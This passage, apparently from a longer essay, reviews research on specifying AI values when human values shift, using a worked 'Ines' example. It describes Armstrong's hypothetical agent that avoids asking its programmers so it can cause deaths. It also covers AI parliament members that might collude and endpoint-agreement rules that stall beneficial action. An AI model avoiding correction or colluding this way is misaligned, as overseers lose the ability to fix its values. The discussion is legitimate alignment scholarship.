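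They had not yet shown how a model trained on the graph would behave, although they were training one on a larger graph. They also hoped that a much more capable system could add new arrows for people to check. That would help only if people can recognize a bad step even when the system explains it persuasively.

### Learning from the history of moral change

Another way to find out which changes are improvements is to look at the changes societies have already made. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected texts from the 13th to the 21st century and trained two language models on each century's writing, as stand-ins for people of the time. They then set three tasks for other AI systems: keeping up with values as they change from century to century, predicting how they will change next, and improving the historical models' values by interacting with them.

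This approach specifies values as a rule for extending moral change into the future. In the prediction task, a system scores better the closer its values are to those of later centuries. This scoring assumes that later values are generally better, which makes sense for changes such as the abolition of slavery. Someone who thinks that a century went morally backwards would have to score that century differently.

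History also happened only once, so nine centuries of writing, nearly all of it in English, can't show whether people rejected slavery because of arguments that would have won in almost any order or whether abolition depended on a few chance events. In the first case, a system could reasonably expect similar arguments to win again, but the texts would look the same in both. Predicting Ines's future N-ratio from her diary would have the same problem. Even if her ratio had risen every year, the diary couldn't show whether it would have risen if she had read different books.

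### Acting only where the endpoints agree

If several ways of reflecting lead to different values, a system could do only what all of those values support. In the last rule in the table, Carroll and colleagues call a way of acting unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. From those that pass, they remove any that scores lower than another on at least one of these reward functions and higher on none.

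Suppose careful reflection would leave Ines with an N-ratio of either 3 or 40. The table gives the effects of four plans compared with doing nothing, scored as before by H − N × S.

| Plan | Happiness | Suffering | Score at 3 | Score at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat a painful disease | +50 | −100 | +350 | +4,050 |
| Found a new settlement | +1,000 | +100 | +700 | −3,000 |
| Do both | +1,050 | 0 | +1,050 | +1,050 |
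| Close such a settlement, if it exists | −1,000 | −100 | −700 | +3,000 |

The system is allowed to treat the disease, because Ines would approve with either ratio, but it is not allowed to found the settlement. Only the signs of the scores matter, so the system doesn't have to compare a unit of value at a ratio of 3 with one at a ratio of 40. This avoids the scale problem in the calculation about waiting.

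But the verdict depends on how someone divides up the decision. The settlement fails on its own but passes as part of a package with the treatment, so the system will refuse the settlement if it treats the disease on Monday and considers the settlement on Tuesday, but may accept both if it considers them together on Monday. The rule also can't choose between the package and the treatment alone, because Ines would prefer the package at 3 and the treatment alone at 40.

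Requiring agreement between endpoints gives existing arrangements special protection. The system may neither found nor close a settlement, so whether there is one in a hundred years depends on whether someone founded it before the rule took effect. The order in which Ines reads therefore no longer affects the decision, but what happened before the rule has more influence.

The person at each endpoint has a veto, so it matters which endpoints count. Carroll and colleagues include every state of mind the person could reach. The converted Bob therefore has a veto too, and in his case the system can only do nothing. Ines could presumably also be brainwashed into believing that the disease is a deserved punishment. If that version of her counts, the system may not treat anyone. Excluding that version requires judging that she came to her belief by a bad route, and the rule was supposed to avoid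 such judgements.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, suggest a less strict arrangement in which a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks acts only when most or all of its members agree. The members could be copies of a single language model, with one trained as a utilitarian, another as a deontologist and another as a defender of common-sense morality. An argument that misleads one member may not mislead the others. Dale and Saad warn that the members could fall into groupthink or collude if they debate before voting.

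Both proposals assume that doing nothing for now is usually safer than acting wrongly. Dale and Saad accept that this is false in some settings, such as driving on a motorway. It may also be false for slower decisions. If a disease causes 100 units of suffering a year, a parliament that takes five years to agree on a treatment allows 500 units that all its members wanted to prevent.

### Keeping the specification open to correction

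A system could instead act on the best current specification and let people change it when they find mistakes. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models takes this approach to the models' values. When aims conflict, a model should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

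Dale and Saad give a similar reason for making AI systems slow to change their values but easy to correct. People can later fix the mistakes a system makes by responding too little to a good argument, but a system that responds too much to a bad one could cause a catastrophe after which nobody could fix anything. They compare civilization to a child who has a long life ahead and can recover from many mistakes, provided none is fatal.

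However, a system may have reason to avoid correction. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the example of an agent that is evenly unsure whether it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it scores outcomes by its present uncertainty, each cake and each death is worth half a point. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake or cause three deaths with equal probability, for an average of 1 point. It can get 1.5 points by causing three deaths without asking, so it doesn't ask.

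The agent's mistake is to judge its future actions by its present values. If it judges each action by the values it would then know to be right, asking is worth 2 points on average, so it asks. But if it can predict that the programmers will choose cakes, asking leads to one cake, worth 1 point, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. To prevent this, Armstrong requires that the agent's actions not change what it expects, on average, to believe about which values are correct. An agent that knows what the programmers will answer must therefore already accept that answer.

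Armstrong's condition is hard to meet if the answer is path-dependent. If the correct N-ratio is whatever Ines reports after reading two essays, her assistant can change the expected answer from 3.25 to 5.5 by reversing their order. Ines could restore the condition by flipping a coin to choose the order, provided the assistant can't influence the flip. She would have to do the same for every other choice that could affect her answer, including who explains the arguments and when she stops.

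Armstrong also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When people replace its old goals u with new goals v, the agent's score becomes

v − E(v) + E(u),

where E(v) is the score it expects under the new goals and E(u) is what it would have expected if it had kept the old ones. If it expected 900 points under the old goals and expects 200 under the new ones, it gets a credit of 700 at the change. It expects 900 either way, so it gains nothing by causing the change or preventing it.

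Such an agent would accept Ines's corrections, but it would not prepare for them. Armstrong notes that it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a slight gain under its present goals. If it acted on her current N-ratio of 1, it might use up everything she would need after moving to 40. It would also have no reason to protect the channel through which she sends corrections.

### Which corrections to accept and how fast

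A specification that people can correct depends on their still being able to recognize its mistakes. Carroll and colleagues note that regularly asking Bob for his preferences may not help once he has become a conspiracy theorist, because he will ask to remain one. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers should therefore regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. They want changes in people's values to be coherent and well informed, to have the person's considered approval, and to stay within limits that prevent manipulation. They also review evidence that asking people about their preferences helps form them, so asking for corrections can influence which corrections people give.

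*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) draws a distinction like Ammann's between changes in moral judgement that a system should follow and changes it should ignore. It argues that applying this distinction requires knowing why people changed their judgements. The reason is often unknown, as it was for most of the changed ratings in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study.

Delay has costs of its own. In a model by three researchers at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, every user has an assistant that keeps a record of the user's values. At each step, the record moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. The user moves a fraction α towards the record, because the assistant is persuasive, and a fraction w towards the values that best suit current conditions. If those conditions change at a steady speed, and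 we ignore the influence of other people, the user ends up behind by

(α + λ) / (λw)

steps' worth of change. With the researchers' default settings of 0.1 for α and λ and 0.05 for w, users are 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence. Raising α to 0.4 leaves them 100 steps behind.

For a fixed specification, λ is zero and the formula has no finite answer, because the record keeps pulling users back towards the same point forever. With the default values of α and w, users' values would change only a third as fast as conditions, and the gap would keep growing. In simulations of a sudden change, users took much longer to recover when the assistant influenced them strongly and updated its record slowly. They kept using the assistant during that time because it still agreed with them.

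The model assumes that there is a best set of values for each moment and that people move towards it through experience. That is plausible for customs that help people cooperate, but Ines can't learn from ordinary life that her N-ratio is too low. The researchers say they make no ethical prescriptions, and in their model a society that adapted well to cruel conditions would score highly.

Setting λ to 1 would reduce the lag to 22 steps, but the record would change with every passing mood and successful manipulation. A slower record averages these out, but it also responds slowly to good arguments. Ines might want different speeds for different decisions. An assistant that chooses her charity donations could follow this month's view, while one that makes an irreversible decision could wait until she has held a view for years.

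### When the system's own moral views change

A language model that interprets Ines's specification may also respond to moral arguments. Dale and Saad consider evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection gave us certain values for reasons unrelated to whether they are correct. They compare this to learning that you believe something about baobab trees only because someone gave you a pill. The belief may still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it.

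Dale and Saad expect problems whether or not designers train a system to respond to such arguments. If the system first encounters them after release, its values may shift in ways nobody has tested. If it learns to accept some of them, it may apply their reasoning too broadly. For example, it might correctly reject prejudice against other species as a product of tribal instincts, and then reject the special importance of friends and family on the same grounds. Hiding the arguments is unlikely to work for long with a capable system, which might find them by itself or wonder why someone had hidden them.

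A system could also pass every test that uses a single argument and still go wrong. Dale and Saad note that if the system has some freedom in how it responds to each argument, a series of arguments could lead it to a position that no single argument would. Similarly, a series of small steps that Ines approved could multiply her N-ratio by ten.

Dale and Saad reason about what might happen and report no experiments, but researchers could test models for path-dependence more directly than they can test people. A developer can start many copies of a model from the same state, show them the same essays in different orders, and then ask each copy the same questions. If answers varied more between orders than among copies given the same order, the model's stated views would be path-dependent. The developer would also need to check the model's decisions, since it might state a new view but keep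 acting as before.

### Choosing a method is a moral choice

Armstrong argues that every way of making human values fully precise involves value judgements. Where a person's values are underdefined, whoever chooses between the possible answers has to rely on something besides the facts about that person. One of his examples is whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values, which someone would have to decide, probably while sober.

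Methods that use the same facts about Ines also lead to different decisions about the future with four units of happiness for each unit of suffering. If a system uses the value profile she had before reading anything, with an N-ratio of 1, it will create this future. If it follows her view after both essays, it will create the future only if she read the one about torture first. If it averages her two possible endpoints, 3.25 and 5.5, it will get a ratio of about 4.4 and refuse. If it requires both endpoints to agree, it will neither create such a future nor end one that already exists.

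If Ines works out these verdicts first, she may pick the method that gives the verdict she wants. She could reduce this temptation by choosing a method before working out its verdict, or by checking what verdicts it would give in many other cases. She would still have to rely on her present views about good reasoning, and another essay might change those.
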